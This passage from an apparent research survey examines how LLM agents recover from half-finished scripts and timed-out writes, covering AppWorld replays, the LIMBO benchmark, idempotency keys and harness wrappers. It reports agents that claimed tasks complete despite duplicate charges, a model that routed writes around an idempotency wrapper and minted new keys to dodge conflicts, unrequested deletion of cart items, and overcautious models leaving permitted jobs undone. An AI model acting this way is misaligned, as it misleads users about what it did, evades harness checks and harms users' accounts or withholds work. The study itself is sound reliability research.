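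Neither training study covers recovery from half-finished work. Kovalenko and Redchych leave tool failures and timeouts to later research, and HyperTool filtered out examples with tool errors. A small model trained either way may write good scripts but have had no practice handling a charge that might or might not have gone through.

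## Recorded runs in which a script failed halfway

An agent whose script stops partway has to deal with the half-finished work, even if it has had no practice doing so. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied what agents did next, using recorded runs of agents that act by writing Python. The scripts stopped because of ordinary exceptions in the agents' own code, not deliberate tool failures. After about a quarter of the confirmed partial executions, the agent made a harmful change while trying to finish the job, and the damage was still there when the run ended.

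### AppWorld and exact replay

The runs come from AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark that simulates nine everyday applications. *ProST* (2025) lists them as Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. Agents operate the applications through 457 functions. The shopping carts, messages and payments of about 100 fictional people are stored in 101 database tables. A typical task involves one or two applications and takes about 50 lines of code. The agent writes and runs this code one script at a time.

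Because everything runs on one machine, a researcher can reset the databases to the start of a task, rerun the recorded scripts without a language model, and pause anywhere to inspect the data. Live shops and payment services don't allow this. The simulated clock stands still during a task and a fixed seed controls the random numbers, so the second run should make the same changes as the first.

In practice, replay is nearly exact. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,040 recorded continuations of AppWorld tasks. The final database matched exactly in 1,037 of them, and the other three differed only in a randomly chosen delivery time.

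Old recordings are harder to reproduce. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs of a 2024 GPT-4o agent, and only 42 matched the recordings in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When they reset the random number generator before each script, 68 matched. Most mismatches were only in printed text about when a login expires. Even without the reset, 66 runs matched the recorded database changes and verdict.

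### From 13,988 runs to 200 episodes

Trofimov and Novikov first used a program to search the code of 13,988 runs. It found 1,897 scripts that had stopped with an error after at least one write, about one for every seven runs. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the script and issued the same writes again.

That isn't a rate of harm, because setting a value twice may change nothing, and a write above the failing line may never have taken effect. To find out what had happened, the researchers replayed a sample of episodes, each consisting of a failed script and everything the agent did afterwards. By then the list had grown to 1,917 episodes, because their program recognised one more agent's way of calling the applications. Models released before 2025 supplied 1,403 of them, so the researchers drew 100 at random from the older models' episodes and 100 from the newer models'.

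They replayed each episode and copied the databases before the failed script, after it, and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two copies shows whether the script changed anything before it stopped. Comparing the second with the third shows what the agent did next.

Two language models then labelled each episode independently, without knowing which model had produced it. An action counted as harmful if it made a change that the task didn't allow. For example, buying the wrong product was harmful, but putting it in the cart without buying it was acceptable. The two models agreed on whether there was a harmful action in 169 of the 200 episodes. A researcher reviewed the resolved disagreements and all the harmful cases. In a blind check of 60 episodes on which the models agreed, the researcher gave the same label to 59. Any remaining errors are therefore more likely to be harm that both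 models missed than false alarms.

AppWorld's own tests could not replace these labels. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to 48 tasks and repeated the last write in each. In six tasks, the repeat created an extra payment request or queued a song twice, and the tests still passed. A failing test also doesn't show whether the damage came before or after the script stopped.

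The database copies were faulty at first. The copying software skipped large tables, so it missed every change to a shopping cart, and some copies were empty, which made it look as if data had disappeared. Trofimov and Novikov found these faults by testing the software on changes they knew had happened.

### How often recovery did harm

In 145 of the 200 episodes, the databases showed that the script had partly executed. In another 51 they showed no trace of the write, and in the other four a failed copy left it unclear whether the script had partly executed. The researchers couldn't determine the outcome of two of the 145 episodes. In 30 of the remaining 143, or 21%, the agent made a harmful change.

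The estimate for the whole list is higher, at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%), because the older models did harm more often and make up most of the list. Their rate was 29.5%, compared with 14.6% for the newer group. The estimate is weighted so that each older episode in the sample represents about 14 on the list and each newer one about five.

This rate covers only scripts that had already failed after a write. Across all of the roughly 14,000 runs, the same weighting gives a rough estimate of 300 harmful recoveries, or about 2%. The estimate leaves out any harm after partial executions that the databases couldn't confirm.

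| Model | Harmful recoveries, out of confirmed partial executions | Duplications | Deletions | Wrong new writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four other models | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 30 of 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

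In all 30 cases the harm remained at the end of the run. The writes had visibly succeeded, and the agents could have found them by querying the application. These cases differ from the unknown outcomes in Trofimov and Novikov's earlier catalogue, where a payment may or may not have gone through.

### An address saved twice and a cart emptied

Suppose the user asks for one lamp, delivered to a new flat. The following script is an illustration based on AppWorld's shopping functions, with the login details left out:

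```python
address = apis.amazon.add_address(name="Flat", street_address="12 Elm Street")
apis.amazon.add_product_to_cart(product_id=812, quantity=1)
apis.amazon.place_order(payment_card_id=31, address_id=address["address_id"])
```

If card 31 has expired, the last line fails after the first two have taken effect, so the account has a new address and the cart has a lamp in it. Expired cards are a real hazard in AppWorld, and an agent in *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) left itself a note to check expiry dates before ordering.

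The agent reads the error, finds a valid card, corrects the last line and runs all three lines again, repeating the two writes that had already worked. The account now has the address twice. The cart has two lamps, and the order buys both. In one recorded task, gpt-oss-20b created copies of the same address under new names and made 13 harmful writes in all.

Now suppose the user had left a tent in the cart the day before. An agent that wants to avoid buying two lamps might empty the cart as it adds the product, which AppWorld allows with an extra argument:

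```python
apis.amazon.add_product_to_cart(product_id=812, quantity=1, clear_cart_first=True)
```

The order now contains exactly one lamp, but the tent is no longer in the cart. The user didn't ask for its removal and may not notice until later. Three of the four writes the researchers classed as deletions emptied the cart this way, in a call that repeated an earlier addition. The recordings don't establish why the models added the argument. It is a reasonable precaution against duplicates, but it can also delete the other items in the cart.

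The six wrong new writes are more varied. One agent saved an address with the text of a message where the street should be. Others ordered a product nobody had asked for, or bought everything already in the cart. An agent could make these mistakes even if no script failed, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the partial execution caused them.

### Which agents and which applications

The figures mostly describe the shopping application, which was involved in 136 of the 145 confirmed cases. Partial executions were harder to confirm for files, mail and payments, because the database copies covered those applications only partly. Even so, 20 of the 48 unconfirmed episodes with a clear label included a harmful action, and in 15 of those 20 episodes the action followed writes to files, mail or payments.

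Abrich also found repeated payment requests in AppWorld's published runs from 2024, which had no planted fault. Of the 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. These runs weren't selected for having a failed script, so they don't give a second estimate of the same rate.

The choice of models is a bigger problem for anyone building an agent now. Only nine of the 200 episodes used a model from 2026, and one setup of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, supplied 86 of the 100 episodes in the newer group. The lower rate in that group is therefore mostly the rate for one agent. Its deletions and wrong writes can't be attributed to newer models in general, or even to gpt-oss-20b, because another harness might have produced different mistakes. Leaving out gpt-oss-20b raises the harm rate to 19 of 66, so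 the overall finding doesn't depend on that model.

A more capable model may still repeat a write if it is told the first one failed. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped AppWorld agents after a successful write and replaced the confirmation with a false message that the write had failed and changed no data. When the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% with the true confirmation. The false message gave it good reason to try again, so this isn't the same mistake as rerunning a script without checking. But Claude Sonnet 5 evidently doesn't always check the database before repeating a write.

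Trofimov and Novikov's study did not compare scripts with direct calls, so the 24.6% does not measure the extra harm from using scripts. An agent that had saved the address with a direct call would have a record of the save in its context when the order failed. That should make it less likely to save the address again, but nobody has measured this effect on these tasks.

### What a search for repeated calls finds

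A harness can look for duplicates without understanding the task. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that compares the failed script with the next one. It raises an alarm if both call the same function and that function creates something or adds to a quantity. The rule doesn't compare arguments, so saving the same address under another name still triggers the alarm. It raises no alarm for functions that are safe to repeat, or for additions when the script empties the cart first.

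About nine in ten of the rule's alarms were correct. Across the whole sample, including the unconfirmed cases, it caught 21 of 28 duplications (75%). It caught no other kinds of harm, so it found only 21 of the 51 harmful recoveries (41%). In the newer group, where just a quarter of the harm was duplication, it found 15%.

The rule can't find a deletion or a wrong order that happens for the first time, because there is no earlier call to compare it with. Such cases make up 23 of the 30 it missed. The other seven were duplications. The rule checks only the first script after the failure, and only functions that the failed script had already used successfully, so it missed repeats that came later or through another function.

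Counting objects in the database was slightly more precise but no better overall. This check flagged a run if it ended with more copies of an object, or a larger quantity in the cart, than the failed script had left. It found 64% of duplications and 35% of all harm. To catch the rest, a monitor would need to compare the changes with what the user asked for.

### Identifiers chosen by the model

A harness could also prevent duplicates instead of detecting them. With an idempotency key, a repeated call returns the stored result of the first call instead of running again. But when an agent rewrites its script, something has to identify which lines in the new version repeat operations from the old one.

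Trofimov and Novikov first left this to the model. They chose 17 partial executions. Ten had originally led to harm, and in the other seven, repeating a write was legitimate. They replayed each one up to the failure and then let gpt-oss-20b continue for up to 12 scripts. The model had to send its writes through a wrapper function and give each operation an identifier. If it reused an identifier with different arguments, the wrapper reported a conflict.

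| Arrangement | Episodes | Harmful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 17 | 6 |
| Wrapper only records the identifiers | 17 | 6 or 7 |
| Wrapper returns the stored result for a repeated identifier | 17 | 5 |
| Researchers supply the identifiers for the failed script's calls | 10 | 4 |
| Wrapper returns stored results, and the harness rejects writes outside it | 17 | 7 |

The arrangements differ by only one or two episodes, so the differences could easily be chance. Each of the last two rows also includes one outcome that was impossible to determine.

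The model often bypassed the wrapper when it could. In the third arrangement, it sent 503 of its 823 write requests directly to the applications, though most of them failed. Rejecting direct writes ended this with little disruption. After 14 of the 16 rejections, the model made the same call through the wrapper.

Harm didn't fall, because the model gave repeated operations new identifiers, so the wrapper treated them as new and carried them out. When the researchers supplied the identifiers for the completed calls, the wrapper reported three conflicts on repeated work, and each time the model used a new identifier to get around the conflict. The pilot covers one small model and one prompt, and clearer instructions might help, but stronger models have also changed identifiers this way in experiments with injected faults.

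### Identifiers taken from the call

The harness could instead work out the identity from the call itself, by treating two calls to the same function with the same arguments as one operation. Trofimov and Novikov checked which of the 132 harmful writes in the 30 harmful recoveries matched an earlier successful call in the same episode, but they did not run agents with this rule.

| Arguments that must match | Harmful writes matched, of 132 | Recoveries with every harmful write matched, of 30 |
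|---|---|---|
| All except login details | 100 | 14 |
| The same, but ignoring six options such as `clear_cart_first` | 104 | 16 |
| Only the target object, quantities and amounts | 118 | 18 |

Most of the matched writes are duplicates. The strictest rule matches 85% of duplicated writes to an earlier call. The loosest rule also catches copies of an address under new names, but only because it ignores the name and the street, so it would treat a user's home and office as the same address.

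No version of the method fully covers any of the six recoveries with a wrong new write, because the wrong order or record was the first of its kind. The method therefore covers 13 of 17 harmful recoveries with the three main older models, but at most 4 of 11 with gpt-oss-20b. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the agent accepts the stored result, whereas a live agent might change an argument and try again.

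The same rule would also block useful work, which is the larger problem. In 30 of the confirmed episodes, at least 250 writes that the task needed also match an earlier call, and 23 of those episodes involved no harm. For example, an agent puts a product in the cart, has its order rejected and clears the cart. It then has to add the product again before placing a new order. The second addition matches the first, so the harness would return the old receipt and leave the cart empty.

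The needed writes that match an earlier call are all calls to two shopping-cart functions, where the right number of repetitions depends on what has happened in between. Charging an invoice is simpler because each charge names a particular invoice, which should be paid only once. If the invoice script stopped at the eighth customer and the agent reran it from the top, matching on content would return the first seven receipts without charging those customers again. The agent could still retry the eighth charge, because only successful calls count as a match.

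## Experiments that inject faults into writes

Retrying the eighth charge is safe if the bank declined the card, but it may charge the customer twice if the first attempt timed out. The AppWorld recordings contain little evidence about such timeouts because their scripts stopped on coding errors. Researchers therefore make a simulated service fail at a chosen point, let the agent continue, and count the actions the service performed.

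### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the agent tries to charge invoice INV-08 and the request times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout which of three things happened. The request may have failed before the billing system acted on it, the billing system may have taken the payment but the receipt got lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the payment will go through in a minute or two.

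An agent charges the customer at most once if it never retries, and at least once if it retries until it gets a receipt. The Amazon Web Services guidance *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both guarantees as relatively simple and a guarantee of exactly once as more difficult.

Before retrying, the agent can list the payments for INV-08 and charge again only if it finds none. This read-back works if the request failed or only the receipt was lost. If the request is still in the queue, the agent finds no payment and charges again, and then the original request also goes through.

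### Why checking isn't enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that a cleverer check doesn't help. Suppose a billing system can't recognise a repeated charge, and an agent's actions depend only on what it observes. Suppose also that whenever the original request has failed, the agent gets the invoice paid within ten minutes of the timeout.

1. If the original request failed, only a second request can get the invoice paid, so the agent must send one within ten minutes.
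2. Now suppose the original request didn't fail, but goes through after 11 minutes. For the first ten minutes, every query returns the same answer as if it had failed.
3. The agent has observed the same things, so it sends the second request in this case too.
4. The original request then goes through, and the customer has paid twice.

An agent that waits longer fails in the same way when the delay is also longer. An agent that finishes within time T creates a duplicate whenever the original request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, where λ is the time a completed payment takes to appear in the list.

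The proof doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay. The agent can then wait that long plus λ, check once, and trust the answer. Li notes that few services document such a limit. An agent can also avoid the duplicate by giving up or asking a person, but then the invoice stays unpaid or has to wait.

### Repeating a write under the same key

Now suppose the billing system accepts an idempotency key with each charge:

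```python
await charge_invoice("INV-08", idempotency_key="charge-INV-08")
```

Li's other proposition is that the agent can resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer, without knowing which of the three cases it was in. The service has to carry out the request for each key at most once and return the original result to any repeat. If the request is a batch that stopped partway, the service also has to resume where it stopped. The proof is that at most one copy of the request takes effect, because every copy carries the same key, including any still in the queue, and at least one does, because the agent keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement.

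Real services limit how idempotency keys can be used. Stripe, the payment company, may delete a key once it is 24 hours old. If the key is then reused, Stripe treats the request as new, so an agent that resumes on Monday can't rely on a key from Friday to prevent a duplicate. Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different parameters.

Some services may not meet the condition in the proof. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) simulates a service that looks up the key when a request arrives but doesn't reserve it. The original charge passes this check and waits in the queue. When a retry arrives with the same key, the service finds no completed charge under it and processes the retry. It then processes the original too, because it doesn't check again. Retinraj tried every sequence of up to four actions on simulated services. Resending under the original key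 never caused a duplicate when the service reserved keys on arrival, but a single resend could cause one when it didn't. Allowing a resend only after a status check found no trace of the original request prevented these duplicates, as long as the service reported pending requests accurately.

### How often agents duplicate a write

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure what agents do in these situations. It simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks are routine office work, such as billing two or three customers and then emailing the finance team, and each ends with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Li injected 12 kinds of fault, one per run, and counted the actions in the services' own records.

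The study covers 25,930 runs of nine models. Most runs used a simple loop of direct tool calls, and the rest used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI, three harnesses that developers use in practice. The table shows how often agents in the simple loop carried out a write more than once.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The write succeeds but the response gets lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
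| The write succeeds but the server reports an error | HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The write succeeds 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivers the write twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its runs, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

When only the response was lost, the stronger models nearly always checked for the write before retrying and found that it had completed. Checking failed when the write had not yet taken effect. In one run, a post to LinkedIn timed out, and Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, didn't find it and posted again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, and the agent reported the task as complete.

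Waiting before the retry didn't help these agents, because they didn't wait long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a list that the service updates late, and they waited for the documented lag, counted from the error. On one platform, new posts take three minutes to appear. A post that lands 90 seconds after the error is therefore visible only four and a half minutes after the error, and an agent that checks after three minutes finds nothing.

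GPT-6 Astra did best with late writes, duplicating 25% of them. In one of its runs, it asked the simulated on-call operator what had happened instead of posting again. Agents that never re-sent the write created almost no duplicates, whichever model they used.

The 74% score for double delivery depends on how many of the simulated tools accept keys or are harmless to repeat, rather than on the agents. The agents see no error to react to, and every model except GPT-4.1 scored 74% or 75%. Only a key sent with the first request can prevent this duplicate.

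The stronger models duplicated more writes when they had an unreliable way to check whether a write had succeeded than when they had none. When the service's list lagged behind, they duplicated 31% of writes that had succeeded or were about to. When the service had no list, they duplicated only 13%, because they usually asked the operator. The operator always answered truthfully within 15 simulated minutes, which a real company may not manage.

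Users would rarely have found out about the duplicates. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs in the simple loop that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

### What the instructions change

Agents created fewer duplicates when they were told to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late writes. The weaker models accounted for most of the first increase. A user who asks an agent to charge some invoices probably won't add such an instruction, so duplicates may be more common in ordinary use than the table suggests.

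The same kind of instruction can make an agent too cautious. In Retinraj's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to deliver an invoice, open a ticket or charge a card exactly once, and the first attempt timed out. When that attempt had failed, they completed the job in only 39 of 576 runs and left it undone in the rest. In a follow-up, Retinraj added one sentence explaining that "exactly one" meant the final effect, not the number of attempts, and the models completed the job in 276 of 288 runs. In LIMBO, agents completed about 99% of the tasks in which the write had failed, so the rest of the task's wording matters too.

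### Keys, waiting and hidden retries

In LIMBO's standard version, only the billing service and one social platform accept keys. Li made a second version in which every write that isn't safe to repeat accepts one, and told the agents so in the tool descriptions. Four models did the same tasks with both:

| Fault | Duplicates with the standard tools | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
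| Response lost | 9% | 4% |
| False server error | 21% | 6% |
| Write lands late | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stops halfway and times out | 25% | 0% |
| Write delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, although nobody told them to. In 432 cases, a late write led an agent to resend with the original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry. One agent added "-retry1" to the key, which made the retry look like a new request. When the harness attached the keys automatically, agents did everything exactly once in 99% of runs.

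A harness can also wait before it lets a retry through. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking reached 99% exactly-once success, and the average task took under a minute longer. Li then drew the delays at random from a range of 40 seconds to two hours. Even a harness that waited an hour reached only 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys, agents reached 94%, and the average task took a minute and a half. Waiting therefore works well only for a service with a short, known maximum delay.

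Retries that the model can't see did the most harm. Many software libraries resend a request automatically after a timeout or server error. Li imitated this with up to three automatic retries, and exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The stronger models lost the most. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51%, while the weakest of the four models fell from 59% to 48%. A model that would have checked before retrying can't prevent the duplicate, because it already exists when the model receives a result.

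The choice of harness made little difference. Between 26% and 30% of runs had a duplicate in each of the three production harnesses and in the simple loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had no duplicates in any of them when every write accepted a key.

### Wrappers that check before they retry

A developer can also put the read-back in the harness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that does this. After an ambiguous failure, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists. It reports success if the result exists and resends the call with the same key if the result is definitely missing.

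The study covers 300 runs of one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. The agent activates a customer's account and sends a single welcome message in the first task, and records an invoice in the second. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. But the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agent without it was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

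A separate test on the welcome-message task compared three versions:

| Version | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Checks, and never retries | about 80% | about 20% |
| Checks, and retries if the result is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

The version that never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, though the difference may be due to chance. Mansoor and colleagues point out that each retry can introduce another fault or a duplicate.

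A check that looks only for an invoice record can accept half-finished work, because the record may exist without its amount. A developer therefore has to write a separate check for each kind of action.

In LIMBO, a similar wrapper did almost nothing for strong models, because they already checked for themselves. Exactly-once success stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol. Li also tried a fuller wrapper, with a notice to the model that the wrapper would check before any identical retry. This raised the weakest model's success from 59% to 76%, but made GPT-6 Sol less cautious in runs with late writes. It asked the operator in 3% of those runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's check couldn't detect a request that was still on its way, so relying on it was worse than the model's earlier strategy.

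### Finding out what happened after a crash

An agent can avoid duplicating a write without knowing whether the original succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates preventing duplicates from finding out what happened by switching off parts of a harness one at a time. The full harness records each action in a permanent ledger before sending it, and the target service recognises repeats by a stable key. After a crash, the harness compares the ledger with the service's records, a step called reconciliation.

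Xu crashed the harness at chosen points and replayed requests. In 200 trials, the full version never repeated a write, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then switched off only reconciliation and crashed the harness just after the write had taken effect. In all 100 trials, the harness made no duplicate writes but could not determine whether the write had happened. With reconciliation on, it could determine this every time.

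This is consistent with Li's result that resending with the same key both prevents a duplicate and returns the original receipt, because Xu's harness doesn't resend an action it finds unfinished in the ledger. It reports the outcome as ambiguous. A key makes resending safe, but the system still has to resend the action or query the service to learn the outcome. Querying is better if the key may have expired, or if the user has since cancelled the job and a resend might make an unwanted charge.

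Without the ledger and related checks, the harness recovered correctly in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300, and it had no final record of 170 writes that had taken effect.

Writes that changed a case's state only if the case was still in the expected earlier state did not need a key. In a later set of trials where the response was lost or late, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 writes. The other 34 were conditional in this way, so the service refused the second request. A billing tool that charges an invoice only if it is still unpaid would protect the customer in the same way, provided it checks the status and takes the payment in one indivisible step.

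These safeguards slowed the harness to about a seventh of the simplest version's speed. The full version also did not mark an action as finished without saving evidence of it. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

Xu's trials replayed 96 stored model responses against a service that Xu also built. They test the harness and can't show how a live agent would behave after a crash. The simpler versions had no recovery procedure, so part of their poor result follows from the design. The comparison with reconciliation switched off is more informative because nothing else changed.

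Other designs for such systems follow similar rules. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, distinguishes three situations after a crash. If the runtime never recorded an intention to act, it sent nothing. If it recorded one but can certify that it hadn't begun to send the request, it can drop the action. If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown until a receipt or a query confirms it. The runtime never treats a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened.

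A worker that takes over after a crash must also reuse the first attempt's key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a worker that merges a code change and crashes before recording the merge. If the second attempt uses a new key, the code host treats it as new work.

AWS takes a more conservative approach to payments in the example code for its workflow service. Steps normally run at least once, but the example sets the payment step to run at most once and turns retries off. This avoids a second charge, but if the step fails, someone has to find out whether the first charge went through.

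### What carries over to scripts

The agents in LIMBO called their tools directly, and in the three production harnesses the prompt forbade them to write code, so applying the results to scripts is partly inference. The two propositions apply to scripts unchanged, because they concern requests and services regardless of what sends the request. The measured rates are less certain to apply.

The strong models' 0.5% rate depends on the model reading the timeout and deciding to check. In a script, the code has to make that decision. A model might write this:

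```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        receipt = await charge_invoice(invoice["id"])
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        pass
```

If the first charge goes through but its receipt gets lost, the second attempt charges the customer again. The script then has a valid receipt and continues without reporting the timeout to the model. Li's automatic retries work the same way, so a retry loop in the script would probably also cancel out a strong model's caution. None of these studies measures how often models write retry loops around payments.

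A key makes the loop safe if the script creates it once per invoice, before the first attempt:

```python
key = f"charge-{invoice['id']}"
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        receipt = await charge_invoice(invoice["id"], idempotency_key=key)
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        pass
```

If the script generated a random key inside the loop, the billing system would treat every attempt as a new charge.

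A script could also read back the account's charges after each timeout, but it would miss a charge that had not yet gone through. Asking a person protected many of LIMBO's agents, but a script can do this only if the harness provides a tool for it. Otherwise, the script has to stop and return control to the model, which can then ask.

LIMBO's timed-out batch test is the closest match to a script that stops halfway. The agent adds four rows to a database in one call, which times out after adding two. The agent should then look up which rows exist and add only the missing ones. With the standard tools, a quarter of the runs ended with duplicate rows, even though the database list was always up to date. With a key, the service resumed at the third row and no runs ended with duplicates.

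The true rate for scripts could be higher or lower than 25%, because the batch differs from a script in two ways. The batch is easier because the model wrote all four rows itself and still has them in its context, whereas after the invoice script fails, the model may have seen neither the invoices nor the receipts. But the batch is harder because the agent had to guess how much of it had completed, whereas a script that stops at a declined card returns a clear error.

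LIMBO ran parallel calls one after another and injected one fault per run, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if 20 charges timed out together. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case closer to the invoice job, in which one write times out after other steps have finished. Before acting, its method checks whether the key has expired, which steps depend on which, and what effects would remain. It can also leave an outcome as unknown or hand it to a person.

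### Why keys worked here and failed in the AppWorld pilot

Keys removed most duplicates in LIMBO, but identifiers chosen by the model didn't reduce harm in the AppWorld pilot. The two results are compatible because the pilot used the small gpt-oss-20b, while LIMBO's results with keys come mostly from much stronger models. The pilot's 17 episodes were also too few to detect anything but a very large benefit, and its count of harm included mistakes other than duplicates.

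The tasks also differed in what a retry required. An agent in LIMBO repeated a single call and only had to copy the key from the original call, which was still in its context. When the first attempt had a key, only two of 434 retries after late writes changed it. In AppWorld, the model had to identify which calls in its rewritten script were repeats.

A model may not reuse the original key even when the prompt shows it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a single decision after a timeout, with the original key shown and its guarantee explained. Sol and Terra reused the key in all 40 trials under each condition. Luna did too, except when the prompt also showed a useless second key. When that key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 trials, chose the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the label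 was "Alternative key string", it chose correctly in 39. A script that prints log entries from several payments could show the model such extra keys, though the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

Crashes also make it harder for agents to reuse keys. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment in which agents created new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash.

Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry. This is straightforward when the model repeats a direct call. When the model rewrites a script, the harness must first detect that an action in it is a repeat, which is easy for invoice charges but not for additions to a shopping cart.

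## What error messages tell the model

The model could avoid many repeated writes if it knew what the failed script had already done. It usually knows this with direct calls, because each call has its own result, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to put the error message in that result. A script on the same platform returns a single result, which Anthropic documents as containing printed output, error output and a return code. If the script stops before it prints anything, the model has only the error output to work out what the script did.

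### One trace for twenty charges

Suppose the invoice script sends all 20 charges together. The bank declines INV-08, the charge for INV-13 times out, and the other 18 go through. If the script uses `asyncio.gather` in its default form, the model receives something like this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "script.py", line 2, in <module>
    receipts = await asyncio.gather(
ToolError: card declined
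```

The trace doesn't mention the 18 payments or the timeout, and it doesn't identify the declined invoice. To choose its next step, the model needs to know which calls completed, which definitely failed and which might have gone through. It also needs to know whether it can safely repeat a call. A harness could report the same failure like this:

```json
{
  "stopped_at": "line 2",
  "completed": {
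    "charge_invoice": ["INV-01", "INV-02", "... 16 more"],
    "receipts_saved_in": "receipts.json"
  },
  "failed": [
    {"invoice_id": "INV-08", "reason": "card_declined",
     "retry": "not with this card"}
  ],
  "uncertain": [
    {"invoice_id": "INV-13", "reason": "timeout",
     "idempotency_key": "charge-INV-13",
     "retry": "safe with this key for 24 hours"}
  ]
}
```

With this report, the model can resend INV-13 under its original key, tell the user about INV-08 and add up the saved receipts.

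The harness already has most of this information, because every call from a stub passes through it. It has to wait for the open requests to finish or time out before writing the report. It can't list calls the script never reached, such as the post to the channel, but the model can find those in its own code. The hardest field to fill in is `retry`, because a log of calls doesn't show whether the billing system recognises a repeated charge.

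A runtime can also use such a log directly. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a design in which the model submits a repaired script and the runtime returns the stored outcomes of writes that already completed instead of sending them again. If the repaired script changes the arguments or order of those writes, the runtime instead goes back to calling tools step by step and gives the model diagnostics.

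### What a tool's own error contains

The harness can fill in the reason for a failure only if the tool supplies one. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined what real servers send when a call fails. Mehan took a random sample of 54 repositories in the MCP registry, found ten remote servers that responded, and provoked 21 harmless failures on them, mostly by calling nonexistent tools or sending arguments of the wrong type. The table shows how many of the 21 results contained each piece of information. One column counts only typed fields, which ordinary software can read, and the other also counts what a reader could learn from the text.

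| Information in the result | Typed fields only | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What to change, such as a particular argument | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

An `except` clause can use little besides an error's typed fields, so a script that catches an error and prints only "charge failed" discards the explanation that most of these servers provided.

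Mehan also read the code that builds error results in ten of the sampled repositories. All 12 instances put the explanation in text, and none used a standard error code. MCP puts its hint that a call is safe to repeat in the tool's definition, and error results have no standard field for it, which explains the zero in the typed column. The zero in the other column is less informative because the sample contains no timeouts, rate limits or half-finished writes, where advice on whether a repeat is safe matters most.

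Mehan proposes that each error include fixed fields for software and a separate explanation for people and models. The fields would give the cause, the suggested response, any side effects and whether the call is safe to repeat. A client that didn't recognise an error code would stop. The harness would still have to check the information from the server against its own records.

An error code that identifies the cause of a failure may not be enough for a weak model to choose the right response. Mehan asked two very small models to choose a response to each failure, without carrying it out. When a cause code was added to the error, Llama 3.2 chose correctly 39 times out of 105, down from 42, and a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model 5 times, down from 6. When the error also named the right response, Llama chose correctly 95 times and Qwen 39 times, so Qwen often chose wrongly even when given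 the answer.

### Loud errors, quiet errors and repeated calls

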